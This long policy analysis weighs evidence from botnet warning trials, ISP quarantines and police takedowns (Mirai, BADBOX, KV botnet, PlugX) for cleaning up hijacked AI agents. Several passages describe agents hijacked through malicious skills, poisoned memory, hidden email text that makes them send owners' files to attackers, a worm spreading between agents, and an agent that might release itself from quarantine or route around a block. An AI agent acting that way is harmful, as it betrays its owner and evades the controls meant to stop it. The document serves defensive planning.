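An advisory centre like botfrei.de would be useful to owners of AI agents who sought help. Based on the German and European evidence, it probably wouldn't noticeably reduce the number of hijacked agents in the country by itself.

The most useful product of an advisory centre for hijacked agents would be a repair tool, because few owners will manage the cleanup with only a warning. In their Dutch evaluation, van Eeten and colleagues recommended that a public or central body offer a single cleaning tool, because an ISP that tells customers to run a particular program may be liable if it damages their computers. Such a tool can also report what it finds. If agents' owners consent, these reports could provide the first published count of confirmed hijacks, though only among people who ran the tool.

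Telephone support would be affordable even if agents were so much harder to repair that ten times as many warned owners asked for help as in Germany. The centre would then get about 1,800 requests for every 10,000 warnings. At 11 minutes each, that is some 330 hours of work.

The centre could not find hijacked agents itself, and it would depend on others to warn owners, as botfrei.de depended on ISPs and banks. A clearing house like AbuseHUB could collect reports from model companies, hosting firms, and researchers or police who find lists of victims, and pass each report to the company best placed to contact the owner. This would be harder to organise than in the Netherlands, where nine domestic ISPs covered most of the market. Many of the companies that run models or rent out servers are abroad, and even Dutch banks hesitated for years to share data on infected customers over privacy and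 publicity concerns.

Conficker's rate of decline is a poor guide to how long hijacked agents would last. People may abandon or reinstall an agent much sooner than they replace a PC. That would remove some hijacks quickly, but it would not cancel stolen keys.

Whoever funds such a centre could avoid the weaknesses of these studies by planning the measurement before it opens. Counts of downloads and visits would again be hard to interpret. A better method is to send the warnings in batches, in random order, and compare the share of agents still hijacked among owners who have been warned with the share among those still waiting. The delay would leave some people exposed a little longer, so it should be short, and owners at immediate risk of losing money should be warned first and left out of the comparison.

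## Whether warned owners act: email against quarantine

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their partners have already run trials of this kind with households infected by Mirai, delaying some warnings at random. Understanding their results requires separating compliance from remediation. Compliance means the owner follows the advice in the warning. Remediation means the compromise is gone, or in practice that nobody observes it any more. An owner can comply and stay infected by following every step on the wrong camera. An owner who ignores the email can still remove Mirai by accident, by unplugging the camera because its picture has frozen.

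### The Mirai trial

Çetin and colleagues worked with the European ISP where they had compared three sources of infection data. This ISP puts infected home customers in quarantine, also called a walled garden. Quarantined customers can reach only 41 domains, including those for antivirus companies, Microsoft's updates, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Any other web address leads to a page that explains the infection and how to remove it. The ISP also emails them the same text.

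Customers can leave quarantine by filling in a form about what they did to remove the infection, which restores the connection at once. They lose this option if they are quarantined repeatedly within 30 days. They can also ask the ISP's abuse team to release them, and anyone who does neither gets the connection back after 30 days. The ISP cannot see whether the device is clean, so it learns of a failed cleanup only if the customer appears on a later list of infections.

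From June to October 2017 the researchers only observed while the ISP quarantined 97 customers and showed them its usual notice. In the trial, from November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 newly detected customers to three groups. Forty were quarantined with a rewritten notice that had numbered steps and less jargon, 40 got an email, and 43 got no warning for 14 days. The researchers also followed infected customers on two of the ISP's other networks, a cheaper consumer brand and a business service, where nobody received warnings about such infections.

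A customer counted as clean after 14 days only if no sign of Mirai appeared for another 21 days. This rule matters especially for quarantine, because a camera that cannot reach the internet also disappears from the researchers' data.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, rewritten notice (trial) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, usual notice (observed) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
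| Email only (trial) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning (trial) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| No warning, cheaper brand (observed) | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No warning, business network (observed) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Of every 100 customers in quarantine, 92 became clean, but about 74 would have done so anyway, so quarantine made the difference for about 18. Quarantine also worked faster. After five days, 88% of quarantined customers were clean, compared with 60% of those who got no warning. The rewritten notice did slightly better than the usual one, but the difference could be due to chance.

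The groups were small, so the rough 95% range for quarantine's true gain is wide, from 3 to 33 percentage points. For email, it runs from 15 points worse than no warning to 22 points better. Çetin and colleagues correctly concluded that email had no observable effect, but their trial could easily have missed a useful effect. They chose the group size assuming that cleanup times would have a standard deviation of about 11 hours, but it was 92 to 144 hours, depending on the group.

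Interviews suggest email did so little because many customers never read it. Of the 16 emailed customers who agreed to talk, eight remembered getting the message and six had read it. Of the 60 quarantined customers interviewed, 58 remembered the notice and 54 had read it. The email group still did better than the participants in NICT's home simulation, only 5% of whom picked out the warning.

### Why most infections ended without a warning

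The effect of a warning has to be measured against natural remediation, which was high because any restart or power cut removes Mirai. The rate was lower among business customers, which fits this explanation, since their routers, cameras and video-conferencing equipment are more likely to run day and night. In the control group, 37% of the infections appeared in the darknet data only once or twice and vanished within an hour. The researchers suggest that some of these were storage drives that were infected on a friend's network and then taken home.

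Restarts do not explain why Mirai stayed away. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory and restarted them, which stopped the malware on all seven. They then reconnected the devices to the internet with their factory passwords. Six caught Mirai again, on average within 2 to 47 minutes. The seventh, a camera, was not reinfected because it refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password. Yet most customers in the control group, who knew nothing of the infection, did not reappear as infected for at least three weeks. The researchers checked their tracking for errors, found none that would account for this, and call it a mystery.

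Later reinfection was also rare. Of the 97 customers in the observational phase, five (5%) reappeared in the data during the following five months. That figure leaves out quick reinfections, because anyone seen again within the first 35 days counted as never having been clean. The laboratory test suggests that most reinfections would happen quickly.

### Who followed the five steps

*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a second trial, run with a Dutch ISP and its subsidiary in May and June 2019. The researchers assigned 177 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, email or a control group. A fault in the ISP's mail server stopped 43 emails from going out, so those customers joined the control group, leaving only 16 in the email group. Two weeks after the warnings, a researcher phoned all the customers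 to ask what they had done and interviewed 95 of them, 50 of whom had received a warning.

The notice listed five steps. Adding up the combinations that customers reported gives these totals:

| Step | Customers who took it, out of 50 warned |
|---|---|
| Identify the devices that could be infected | 46 |
| Change the device's password | 24 |
| Restart the device | 26 |
| Reset the router to factory settings | 26 |
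| Change the router's password | 22 |
| All five | 12 |
| None | 4 |

The paper's headline figure is that 92% of warned customers (46 people) took at least one step. But ten of them only identified the device that was probably infected, which does not remove the malware. Only 24% of warned customers did everything the notice asked.

The infection was gone for 90% of customers in quarantine, 73% of those who were emailed and 51% of the control group. At least 31 of the 43 warned customers who got rid of it did so without following all the advice. Some did something simpler that was not in the notice. In the quarantine group, nine customers disconnected the device, six stopped using it and one took it to a recycling centre.

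The link between compliance and cleanup is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. In the final model, taking all five steps instead of none raised the probability of cleanup by 32%, but the result was only weakly significant (p < 0.1). The model also has no separate term for the warning, so part of the 32% may be an effect of quarantine itself, since most people in quarantine took some steps and most in the control group took none. A much clearer result was that cleanup was 54% less likely when the same connection also showed signs of other malware.

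Two-thirds of the quarantined customers who recalled the notice said they had understood it, but understanding it made no measurable difference to how many steps they took. When the researcher asked why they had complied, 19 of 37 said they wanted their internet back, and another nine gave both that reason and the importance of a safe internet.

*The Thing Doesn't Have a Name* (Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) gives a closer view of what people do at home than their own accounts, which can be wrong. Between May and July 2020, an ISP emailed customers who had Mirai infections. A researcher phoned them the next day and asked them to think aloud while they followed the same five steps. None of the 17 who took part had started the steps before the call.

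All were willing, and most struggled:

- Three managed to change the suspect device's password. Four thought it had none, and four did not know how to change it.
- Nine pulled the router's plug when the notice asked for a factory reset, partly because the ISP's help page described both.
- One camera had no maker's name on it, so its owner could not look up instructions.
- Everyone who settled on a suspect chose one device, although the advice applied to every device that might be infected.

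Only four of the 17 people completed all the steps that applied to them, but 14 were clean within four days. Compliance seems to have mattered more here for staying clean than for getting clean. None of the four reappeared in the following two weeks, while five of the other 13 did, including two who had not been clean after four days. The numbers are far too small to prove this, but the pattern makes sense because only a new password or a closed port keeps Mirai out. Three of the 14 people who had become clean were infected again within two weeks, so counting reinfections this early gives a much higher rate than the 5% from the earlier study.

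### Quarantine for malware that survives a restart

Malware on a PC usually survives a restart, so it is a closer match for a hijacked agent. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,208 home customers whom an ISP quarantined between April and October 2017. Most had PC malware, and 275 had Mirai. Forty-four had Conficker (listed as Downadup), nine years after it began to spread.

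After their first quarantine, 69% of customers stayed clean, 4% were clean for at least 30 days and then caught the same malware again, and 27% were still infected. The ISP quarantined many of the last group again, and a month after the first warning only 7% of all customers remained infected.

This study had no control group, so its 73% success rate cannot be compared directly with the 92% for Mirai, but the 73% may reflect a larger effect. At Conficker's typical rate of decline, the number of infected PCs fell by less than 2% in two weeks. Individual PCs must have become clean somewhat faster than that, because new infections partly offset the cleanups, but they almost certainly became clean on their own much less often than Mirai devices did.

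Two-thirds of customers released themselves from their first quarantine, and 71% of them turned out to be clean, against 75% of those whom staff released after asking for evidence. Self-release worked less well the second time. Of the 195 customers who released themselves from a second quarantine, 102 were still infected. They typically left after less than four hours, while those who had fixed the problem took eight. Some had evidently learned that they could get out without repairing anything. But customers in a second quarantine were also harder cases to begin with, so self-release only partly explains the decline.

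Quarantine creates more support work than an advisory centre does. The 1,208 quarantined customers sent 1,575 forms and 2,027 emails, and staff recorded another 966 conversations by phone, in shops or on social media. Of these customers, 39% contacted the general help desk and about 7% asked for a paid technician. Calls and emails to Germany's advisory centre equalled less than 2% of the number of warned users. At the quarantined customers' rate of contact, quarantining 100,000 households would produce about 380,000 forms, emails and conversations.

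Quarantine can also cause harm. About 10% of the customers complained about the disruption, and 3% threatened to cancel their contracts. Many complaints came from people running businesses on home connections, including shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic. Payment terminals stopped working, and two shop owners said they had to close. Quarantine could also cut off a household's telephone or medical alarm if it uses the same connection, unless the ISP exempts it. The ISP did not quarantine anyone at weekends, and staff sometimes spared ransomware victims, who already knew about the infection and might need the internet to recover their files. Customers in the later Mirai studies suggested a warning before the cut-off and an abuse team they could reach in the evening.

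False positives were uncommon but hard on the customers affected. In a few cases a paid technician found no infection and sent the customer back to the abuse team, so the customer stayed in quarantine longer. The ISP's data came mostly from sinkholes, which rarely flag a clean connection. A detector for hijacked agents would be far less reliable. In the earlier example of ten million users, quarantining households based on its results would cut off more with clean agents than with hijacked ones.

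### Warnings about devices that are only vulnerable

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied 1,688 customers with devices that attackers could misuse without taking them over. The devices answered certain network requests from anyone, so an attacker could send one a small request that appeared to come from a victim, and the device would send the victim a much larger reply.

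The ISP warned people about these flaws once a week. Its quarantine could hold only 100 customers at a time, and infected customers had priority. The ISP filled the free places, emailed some of the remaining customers and left the rest alone, so the groups were more or less random. The researchers counted a device as fixed if it did not appear in any scan in January 2018. By that measure, the device was fixed for 87% of customers who had only been quarantined, 75% of those who had only been emailed, and 53% of those who had received no warning.

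The 53% baseline for unwarned customers is too high because it counts as fixed everyone who appeared in the scans only once. Nearly 30% of unwarned customers were in this group, perhaps because somebody had brought a laptop or music player to the house for a day. Under 1% of warned customers were seen only once, since a device visible for one day is unlikely to be visible on the day of the warnings. Leaving out everyone seen only once would lower the baseline to about a third. The raw figures therefore probably understate the effects of both email and quarantine.

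Of the 496 warned customers, 16% told the ISP that they wanted to keep the vulnerable setting because they needed it to play games with friends, reach their files or watch a security camera from elsewhere. Another 11% complained about the disruption, including people who were travelling and could not reach their backups at home. An ISP that warned owners of exposed agents would meet the same resistance, since some of those owners opened their agents to the internet on purpose.

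The three studies with a comparison group become easier to compare if the baseline is taken out. If a share *n* becomes clean without a warning and a share *w* becomes clean with one, then the warning fixes this share of the cases that would otherwise have remained:

(*w* − *n*) / (1 − *n*)

| Study | No warning | Email | Quarantine | Remaining cases fixed by email | Remaining cases fixed by quarantine |
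|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2017–18 | 74% | 77% | 92% | 12% | 69% |
| Mirai, 2019 | 51% | 73% | 90% | 45% | 80% |
| Vulnerable devices, 2017 | 53% | 75% | 87% | 47% | 72% |

Quarantine fixed 70% to 80% of the cases that remained after natural cleanup each time. The 2018 study of PC malware fits the same range if almost no infections cleared up on their own. Email is harder to judge. The 2017–18 result is compatible with a moderate effect, and the 2019 result rests on 11 people. The best evidence is therefore the study of vulnerable devices, where email fixed nearly half. All the emails came from the customer's own ISP, and all the studies come from one research group working with one or two companies.

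Japan's self-check website could not establish how many infected users fixed the problem, because most did not return for a second check. *Am I Infected?* reports that the site found malware on the connections of 171 of its 114,747 users between February 2022 and May 2024. Only 67 checked again at least a day later, and 59 of them were clean, which is 88% of those who returned but 35% of all infected users. The true share could be as high as 95% if everyone who stayed away had also fixed the problem. Many probably had, since 25 owners of vulnerable devices said in a survey that they had completed the repair, and 16 of them had not returned to check. A repair tool for agents that reports only when an owner runs it would also miss repairs by owners who did not run it again.

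### What the owner of a hijacked agent would have to do

No one has run a trial with owners of hijacked agents, so the best available method is to compare the repairs. An owner who does not know where the hijack resides would need to take five steps:

| Step | What it involves | Closest step in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Shut down the program and anything that restarts it, such as a scheduled task | Restarting or unplugging the device |
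| Revoke keys and tokens | Cancel the AI company's key, end other sessions and withdraw the agent's permissions at every connected service | None; changing the device's password is only loosely similar |
| Remove skills | Delete them and any malware they installed | Running a virus scanner on a PC |
| Clear memory, settings and schedule | Delete the agent's saved files, or find the attacker's text in them | None |
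| Reinstall | Install a fresh copy from the official source, with new keys and without a backup made after the hijack | Resetting the router to factory settings |

A simple restart removed Mirai from many households' devices, but stopping a hijacked agent only pauses the hijack, because altered files survive a restart and attackers can use copied keys without the agent.

Revoking keys has no real counterpart in botnet cleanup, because nobody with an infected camera had to deal with other companies. The owner of an agent connected to Gmail, GitHub and a messaging app has to remember all three services and revoke the agent's access in the settings of each. It is safer to revoke the old keys from another device and create new ones only after reinstalling, because an attacker who still controls the agent or the computer may get the new keys too.

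Clearing an agent's memory is new in a different way, because the owner has to judge text. A router's factory settings are known to be clean, but an agent's memory holds the owner's preferences and may also contain a malicious sentence. The safe choice is to delete everything, and some people will refuse. In the home observations, one small-business owner would not reset his router because he would have had to set up its port forwarding again.

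Owners who followed only some of the instructions often still got rid of Mirai, because restarting or unplugging the device was enough. If an agent is hijacked in several places and needs three of the five steps, an owner who takes only two leaves the attacker in control. The share of warned customers who took every step, 24%, is therefore a better guide to how many agents would be fully repaired than the share whose devices became clean. Agent owners may do better than 24%, since they installed the program themselves and recently, or worse, because the steps are harder. Bouwmeester and colleagues noted that manufacturers' instructions for some persistent malware on home storage drives already ran to 20 or more steps.

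Telling owners whether their cleanup worked would help. People in the home observations kept asking whether the virus had gone, and nobody could tell them. A quarter of the customers in the 2018 study needed extra help even though cleanup tools existed for their PCs. An owner who has deleted an agent's memory has no comparable tool to confirm that the hijack is over, so a program that checks this is as important as the warning.

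### Blocking the connection of a household with an agent

Quarantine would stop many agents that run at home, because they call a model over the internet and cannot act if the ISP blocks the model company. The ISP would block it unless it was on the list of permitted sites, and the 41 permitted domains described in the Mirai study were chosen for people cleaning PCs and cameras. The agent would stop sending mail and following the attacker's orders until the quarantine ended or the owner took the laptop to a café, but any keys the attacker had stolen would still work during the quarantine.

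The same block would hinder the repair. The owner has to reach the AI company's key settings, the security pages of each connected account and the official download site, so the ISP would have to permit far more domains. Each added domain could give the agent a way around the block, particularly if it runs a model on the owner's computer. Rodríguez and colleagues report that submitting an empty form was enough to restore the connection, so such an agent might even end the quarantine itself.

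An ISP could in principle block only the web addresses that AI agents use and leave the household online, because AI companies often serve agents from different addresses than their chat websites. This would avoid most of the harm to work and emergency use, but it would also remove the main motive for acting, since most people in quarantine complied to get their internet back.

Blocking the home connection does not stop an agent that runs on a rented server. The server connects through the hosting company, so the agent keeps reading mail and taking orders while its owner is stuck on the ISP's notice page. Unless the ISP allows access to the hosting company's website, the owner has to use a phone's mobile connection to log in and switch the server off. The ISP would also have no reason to act, since the server's traffic carries the hosting company's address. Only the hosting company can cut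 that agent off from the internet, and only the AI company can cut off an agent it runs itself.

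## Police takedowns and remote repair

Police can act against a botnet without waiting for device owners. They can take down the command servers by seizing or blocking them, which stops the orders, or they can send commands to the infected devices to remove the compromise. The U.S. Department of Justice calls both "disruption", so readers of its announcements could easily conclude that millions of devices have been cleaned when only the servers were taken down. A takedown leaves the malware on every device, and the attackers or their rivals may regain control.

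### Germany's BADBOX sinkhole

In December 2024 the BSI cut off hackers' access to about 30,000 devices in Germany, including digital picture frames and media players, that were sold with the BADBOX malware already installed. Criminals could use the malware to secretly create email accounts, commit advertising fraud and route their traffic through the household's connection. According to The Record's *Germany cuts hacker access to 30,000 devices infected with BadBox malware*, the law required every German ISP with more than 100,000 customers to redirect BADBOX traffic to the BSI's sinkhole. The agency said there was no immediate danger "as long as the BSI maintains the sinkholing measure".

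That condition matters because the sinkhole changed nothing on the devices. BADBOX is part of the firmware, and Falé writes in *BADBOX Botnet Is Back* that infection at that level is exceptionally difficult to remove. Whenever an infected device starts up, it contacts its command server, which can send it new programs. An infected picture frame would presumably start receiving commands again if its owner took it abroad.

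The BSI advised owners who received a warning to disconnect the device or stop using it. But it named no products, because sellers offer identical devices under different names, and it gave owners no tool for checking a device, as heise online's *BSI paralyzes communication of 30,000 BadBox drones* pointed out. Households had to guess which device the warning meant, and some owners in the Mirai trials had already failed to identify theirs.

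Falé, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, soon counted more than 192,000 infected devices worldwide, most of them in Russia and China. Bitsight took over one of the botnet's domains and logged over 160,000 internet addresses in a day, nearly all from smart TVs made for the Russian company Yandex and one model of Hisense phone. The German operation made no difference to Bitsight's data. Even if the 192,000 included all 30,000 German devices, the German sinkhole covered less than a sixth of the botnet. By March 2025 a successor had reached a million Android devices, according to Dataconomy's *Badbox 2.0 malware is infecting a million Android devices right now* (2025). A national sinkhole can protect households in one country, but the criminals keep control of infected devices elsewhere.

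### The March 2026 seizures

On March 19, 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). Most were products such as video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, and some of the resulting attacks reached a record 30 terabits per second.

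American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police went after the people running the botnets. The department says the aim was to disrupt the botnets' communications in order to prevent new infections and limit future attacks. It does not mention removing malware from any device.

Bitsight had been recording Aisuru's attack orders since February, so it could measure the effect. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) gives these figures:

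| Period | Attack orders per day |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the seizures | About 1,559 |
| March 19 to mid-April | None recorded |
| After April 15 | About 521, with gaps of several days |

The botnet returned at a third of its former rate and never regained its earlier level. Bitsight was seeing no new attack orders when it published its report in the summer. This was a substantial success for the websites that Aisuru had been flooding.

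The botnet may have been active during part of the three weeks of apparent silence, because Bitsight lost its own connection to the botnet at the same time and regained it only after finding a new version of the malware. In the week of March 24 it counted 123 command-server addresses that it had never seen before, so the operators were working hard to get back and may have sent orders that nobody recorded. The figures also count orders, which are a poor guide to infections because an attacker can send fewer orders to just as many bots. No one appears to have published how many of the three million devices were still infected a few months later.

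Those devices were still open to other attackers. Krebs on Security (2026), reporting on the seizures, noted that several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same vulnerable devices.

The operators also adapted. In late June Bitsight saw Aisuru's bots scanning for a debugging service that many Android devices leave open, and using it to install a program that lets criminals route traffic through the household's connection. The program finds its command server through the Ethereum Name Service instead of an ordinary domain name. This directory is stored on the Ethereum blockchain, which thousands of computers around the world maintain copies of. Kimwolf's newest version does the same, and if that fails it tries an address on Tor, a network that hides where a server is. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers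 say*, this leaves investigators with no company to serve with an order and no domain record to seize.

This version was already active in February, a month before the seizures. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found that the developers had added one of its functions in response to server takedowns in December 2025. Police arrested a Canadian man in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf, but CyberScoop reports that it is unclear whether the same people are behind the new version. Police may still be able to arrest attackers who hide their servers well, but an arrest, like a server takedown, leaves the malware in place.

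### Deleting the KV botnet from routers

In 2018 the FBI acted against VPNFilter, a botnet of routers, by seizing a domain. In later operations it removed the attackers' capabilities from the routers and blocked them from returning. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, described this shift in CyberScoop's *Inside the FBI's router takedown that cut off APT28's 'tremendous access'*.

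The KV botnet is the best documented example. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, used hundreds of American home and small-office routers to make its attacks look like local traffic. Nearly all were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. In December 2023 the FBI asked a judge in Texas for permission to repair them remotely. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* sets out the plan:

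1. Send the botnet's own command for collecting information about its members. A clean router could not receive or answer it, so every reply came from an infected one.
2. Send the malware's own delete command to each infected router in the United States.
3. Change the router to stop the attackers from easily reinfecting it. The public copy blacks out the details, but the steps included blocking contact with the rest of the botnet.
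4. Stop any encrypted connection that the malware had opened for the attackers.
5. Repeat all this as needed for 14 days.

The FBI tested the delete command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet, and reported no effect on legitimate files. It did not remove any other malware from the routers. It also asked to delay telling the owners for up to 60 days. Because it often had only an internet address, it would then notify them through their ISPs and publish an announcement.

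Restarting a router reverses the FBI's protective changes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Officials present this as a safeguard for owners, but it is also the operation's main weakness. A restart would have removed the KV malware anyway because, like Mirai, it was stored only in memory. The FBI's real contribution was to block reinfection, and a power cut could undo that block. The department acknowledged that the repaired routers remained vulnerable and urged people to replace them.

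The attackers noticed almost at once. The judge signed the warrant on December 6, and on December 8 the attackers spent eight hours straight trying to break into routers again. *KV-botnet*, a report by Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, counted 3,045 devices that the attackers contacted over four days, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet.

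Black Lotus Labs reports a "net reinfection rate" of 20.69%, because 630 of the 3,045 devices interacted with the attackers' server on more than one day. But the devices were all over the world, and the main part of the botnet had been gaining only about 100 bots a month, so most of the 3,045 had probably never been in that part. The rate therefore doesn't show that a fifth of the FBI's repairs failed. Lumen also blocked the attackers' servers on its own network on December 12 and again in January. By the end of that month the main part of the botnet was inactive, but nobody can say how much of this was due to the FBI. Another part, which the FBI apparently had not targeted, shrank from about 1,500 bots to 650 and kept running.

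Volt Typhoon began rebuilding in September 2024. In little more than a month it had broken into nearly 30% of the online Cisco routers of one type, mostly in Asia, according to SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet's restoration underway*. Cyber Daily reported that some of the infected devices had belonged to the botnet before the FBI's operation, but that the rebuilt botnet was far smaller. The repair therefore did not make the devices safe, but it set the attackers back by about nine months and probably kept their network smaller for longer.

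### Moobot and the April 2026 reset

Criminals first installed the Moobot malware on Ubiquiti routers whose owners had kept the publicly known factory password. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, then used Moobot to install its own spying tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* describes how, in January 2024, the FBI used Moobot to copy and delete stolen data and malicious files on hundreds of routers. The FBI then changed the routers' firewall rules so that nobody could manage them from the internet.

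The FBI also temporarily collected routing information that would reveal GRU attempts to interfere, but not the content of people's traffic. The FBI had tested the procedure on the relevant Ubiquiti models, and it asked ISPs to tell the owners. Owners could undo the firewall change with a factory reset or through the router's settings page at home.

A factory reset also restores the factory password, which is how the criminals had got in. Owners who reset the router without choosing a new password would remove the FBI's protection and leave the router open to the same attack. Yet the department advised owners to do a factory reset, to clear malicious files, before updating the router and changing its password. The operation is best understood as a way to hold the attackers off until owners could secure their routers.

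The operation announced on April 7, 2026 dealt with a different kind of compromise, in which the routers contained no malware. The GRU had broken into TP-Link routers and changed their DNS settings, which determine which server devices ask for a website's numeric address. The router passes these settings to every phone and computer in the home. For selected victims, the GRU's servers gave false addresses that led to imitations of services such as Microsoft Outlook's web mail, where the GRU captured passwords and session tokens. Leatherman told CyberScoop that the hijack was virtually invisible to users because the attackers relied on the router's own tools.

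According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, the FBI's commands collected evidence of what the GRU had done, reset the DNS settings so that the router would get legitimate ones from the household's ISP, and closed the route the attackers had used to get in. The government tested the commands on the affected hardware and firmware, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Owners can reverse the changes with the reset button or the router's settings page, and the FBI again worked through ISPs to notify them.

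The number of routers the operation repaired is uncertain. The department reports only that the GRU had used routers in more than 23 states. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts the number in the thousands, without citing a source, and gives a worldwide total of more than 18,000 compromised routers by December 2025.

This kind of police action can extend beyond hundreds or thousands of devices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the FBI also acted in 2024 against a Chinese-run botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other consumer devices in the United States and abroad, and the attackers tried and failed to stop it.

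### Deleting PlugX from PCs

The operation against PlugX, a program that Chinese state-backed hackers used to steal files from Windows PCs, is a closer match for a hijack that survives a restart. The version involved spread through USB sticks and ran whenever the computer started. This version always contacted the same command server at a numeric address written into its code, so redirecting a domain name to a sinkhole would not have worked. French police instead gained access to the server itself.

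The French company Sekoia.io had found that the server could send PlugX an order to delete itself. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, an infected PC that received the order would delete the files PlugX had created and the Windows settings that started it. The PC would then write a small temporary script, stop PlugX, and run the script, which would delete the program, its folder and then itself. The FBI tested the order and found that it affected no legitimate files. It requested the internet address of every PC that contacted the server, and sent the order only to those in the United States.

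The operation removed the PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks between August 2024 and January 3, 2025, under nine successive warrants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. Internet service providers were to tell the owners afterwards.

At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, and the number of computers and networks the operation cleaned was about 9% of that. The share of infected PCs cleaned must have been higher, because one PC can appear under many addresses over fifteen months, but nobody knows by how much. The operation could reach only PCs that were switched on, online and still infected. In December the FBI told the court that the rate of disinfection had been consistent since August and that numerous PCs were still infected.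 The steady rate suggests that the operation was not close to running out of PCs to clean when it ended a few weeks later.

PlugX could also come back if somebody plugged in an old infected USB stick. The order cleaned the computer, but the affidavit's list of deletions does not include infected USB sticks, so one might reinfect the PC. The Stack reported that more than twenty countries responded when Sekoia offered the method to other governments, although it was unclear how many had deleted anything.

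The table sets the four repairs side by side.

| Operation | Change the FBI made | How an owner can undo it | Weakness that remained | Devices repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV botnet, December 2023 | Deleted the malware and blocked the botnet | Restart the router | No more security updates | Hundreds in the US |
| Moobot, January 2024 | Deleted malicious files and blocked remote management | Factory reset or settings page | Factory password | Hundreds |
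| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | Deleted the malware | Nothing to undo | Infected USB sticks | About 4,258 US computers and networks |
| TP-Link routers, April 2026 | Reset DNS settings and closed the attackers' way in | Factory reset or settings page | Old firmware on many routers | No official count |

### Breakage, consent and reinfection

In a remote repair, police alter the property of people who have done nothing wrong, and they might break something. Officials say that they test every command on the affected models first, that their changes are reversible, and that the operations did not affect normal functions. No outside body appears to have checked the last claim. A household whose router failed during one of these operations might have replaced it without suspecting the FBI.

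A change can also work as intended and still remove something the owner wanted. Blocking remote management on the Ubiquiti routers shut out the GRU, but it would also have shut out an IT contractor who managed a small firm's router remotely. The 2026 DNS reset gave each household its ISP's settings, so an owner who had previously chosen a service that filters out adult websites would not have got it back. These losses are small compared with a foreign intelligence service reading the owner's mail, and an owner who knows about the change can fix them in minutes.

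The harder objection is that most owners did not know about the repairs beforehand. iTnews reported that the FBI changed the TP-Link routers without their owners' prior knowledge, and that it did something similar in 2021, when it removed attackers' backdoors from Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The FBI argues that early notice would also alert the attackers, who could then alter the malware before the repair was complete.

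The evidence supports that argument. Volt Typhoon reacted to the KV operation within two days, even without an announcement. According to an April report by Krebs on Security (2026), the GRU group behind the TP-Link hijacks had earlier used malware on a smaller number of routers, which Britain's cyber security centre described in August 2025. The next day, the group dropped the malware and began changing DNS settings in bulk. Asking thousands of owners for permission would have been slow and public, and the Dutch trials give little reason to expect that most would have answered an email.

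Secrecy during an operation does not prevent police from telling owners afterwards. Officials defend the changes they make to devices as reversible, but owners can reverse a change only if they know about it, and the FBI relies mostly on ISPs to tell them. It has not published how many owners received a notice. Notices that ISPs send by email will probably reach few owners, for the reasons seen in NOTICE and the Mirai trials. A phone call, or a notice page that does not cut off the connection, would give more owners a chance to reverse the repair.

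Reinfection is the most serious objection, and officials largely accept it. All three router operations left old or badly configured devices in people's homes, and the Department of Justice told owners to update or replace them. The department argues that blocking the attackers gains time. Leatherman, explaining the 2026 operation, said that "sounding the alarm wasn't enough". Gaining time is a good reason to act when attackers are stealing passwords, but the time is useful only if somebody uses it to fix the weakness. The manufacturers had stopped supporting many of these routers, and their owners had kept using them anyway.

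Remote repair has one clear advantage over a takedown. When a command server returns, a device that still carries the malware can start receiving commands again immediately, as some of Aisuru's bots may have done in April 2026. To regain control of a repaired router, the attackers must find it and break in again. With the KV botnet, this took them many hours, during which Lumen could see and block them.

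### Taking down a network of hijacked agents

Whether police could cut off hijacked AI agents depends on how the attacker communicates with them. If a malicious skill downloads password-stealing software from the attacker's server, or altered settings tell an agent to fetch instructions from a web address, police could seize that server or address as they would for a botnet. Police could then list the internet addresses of the agents that kept connecting to it. For a country that has no count of hijacked agents, that list would be almost as useful as the takedown.

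Many hijacks would not depend on a server or domain that police could easily seize. Carbonato's operators sent orders to their agents through Telegram, and police cannot redirect Telegram's domain without cutting off everyone else who uses it. Only Telegram can close the attackers' account. An agent that follows hidden text in an email may send its owner's files straight to the attacker and have no further contact with them. In Zhang and colleagues' worm experiment, infected agents passed the instructions on in chat messages, with no central point.

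Kimwolf's use of Ethereum shows that botnet operators will work to avoid relying on a server that police can find through a domain. Its bots look up the server's address through one of five public Ethereum services. ISPs could block all five, but this would also block legitimate users, and the bots would then switch to the Tor address. An attacker who controls agents through an ordinary chat or mail service has even more legitimate users to hide among.

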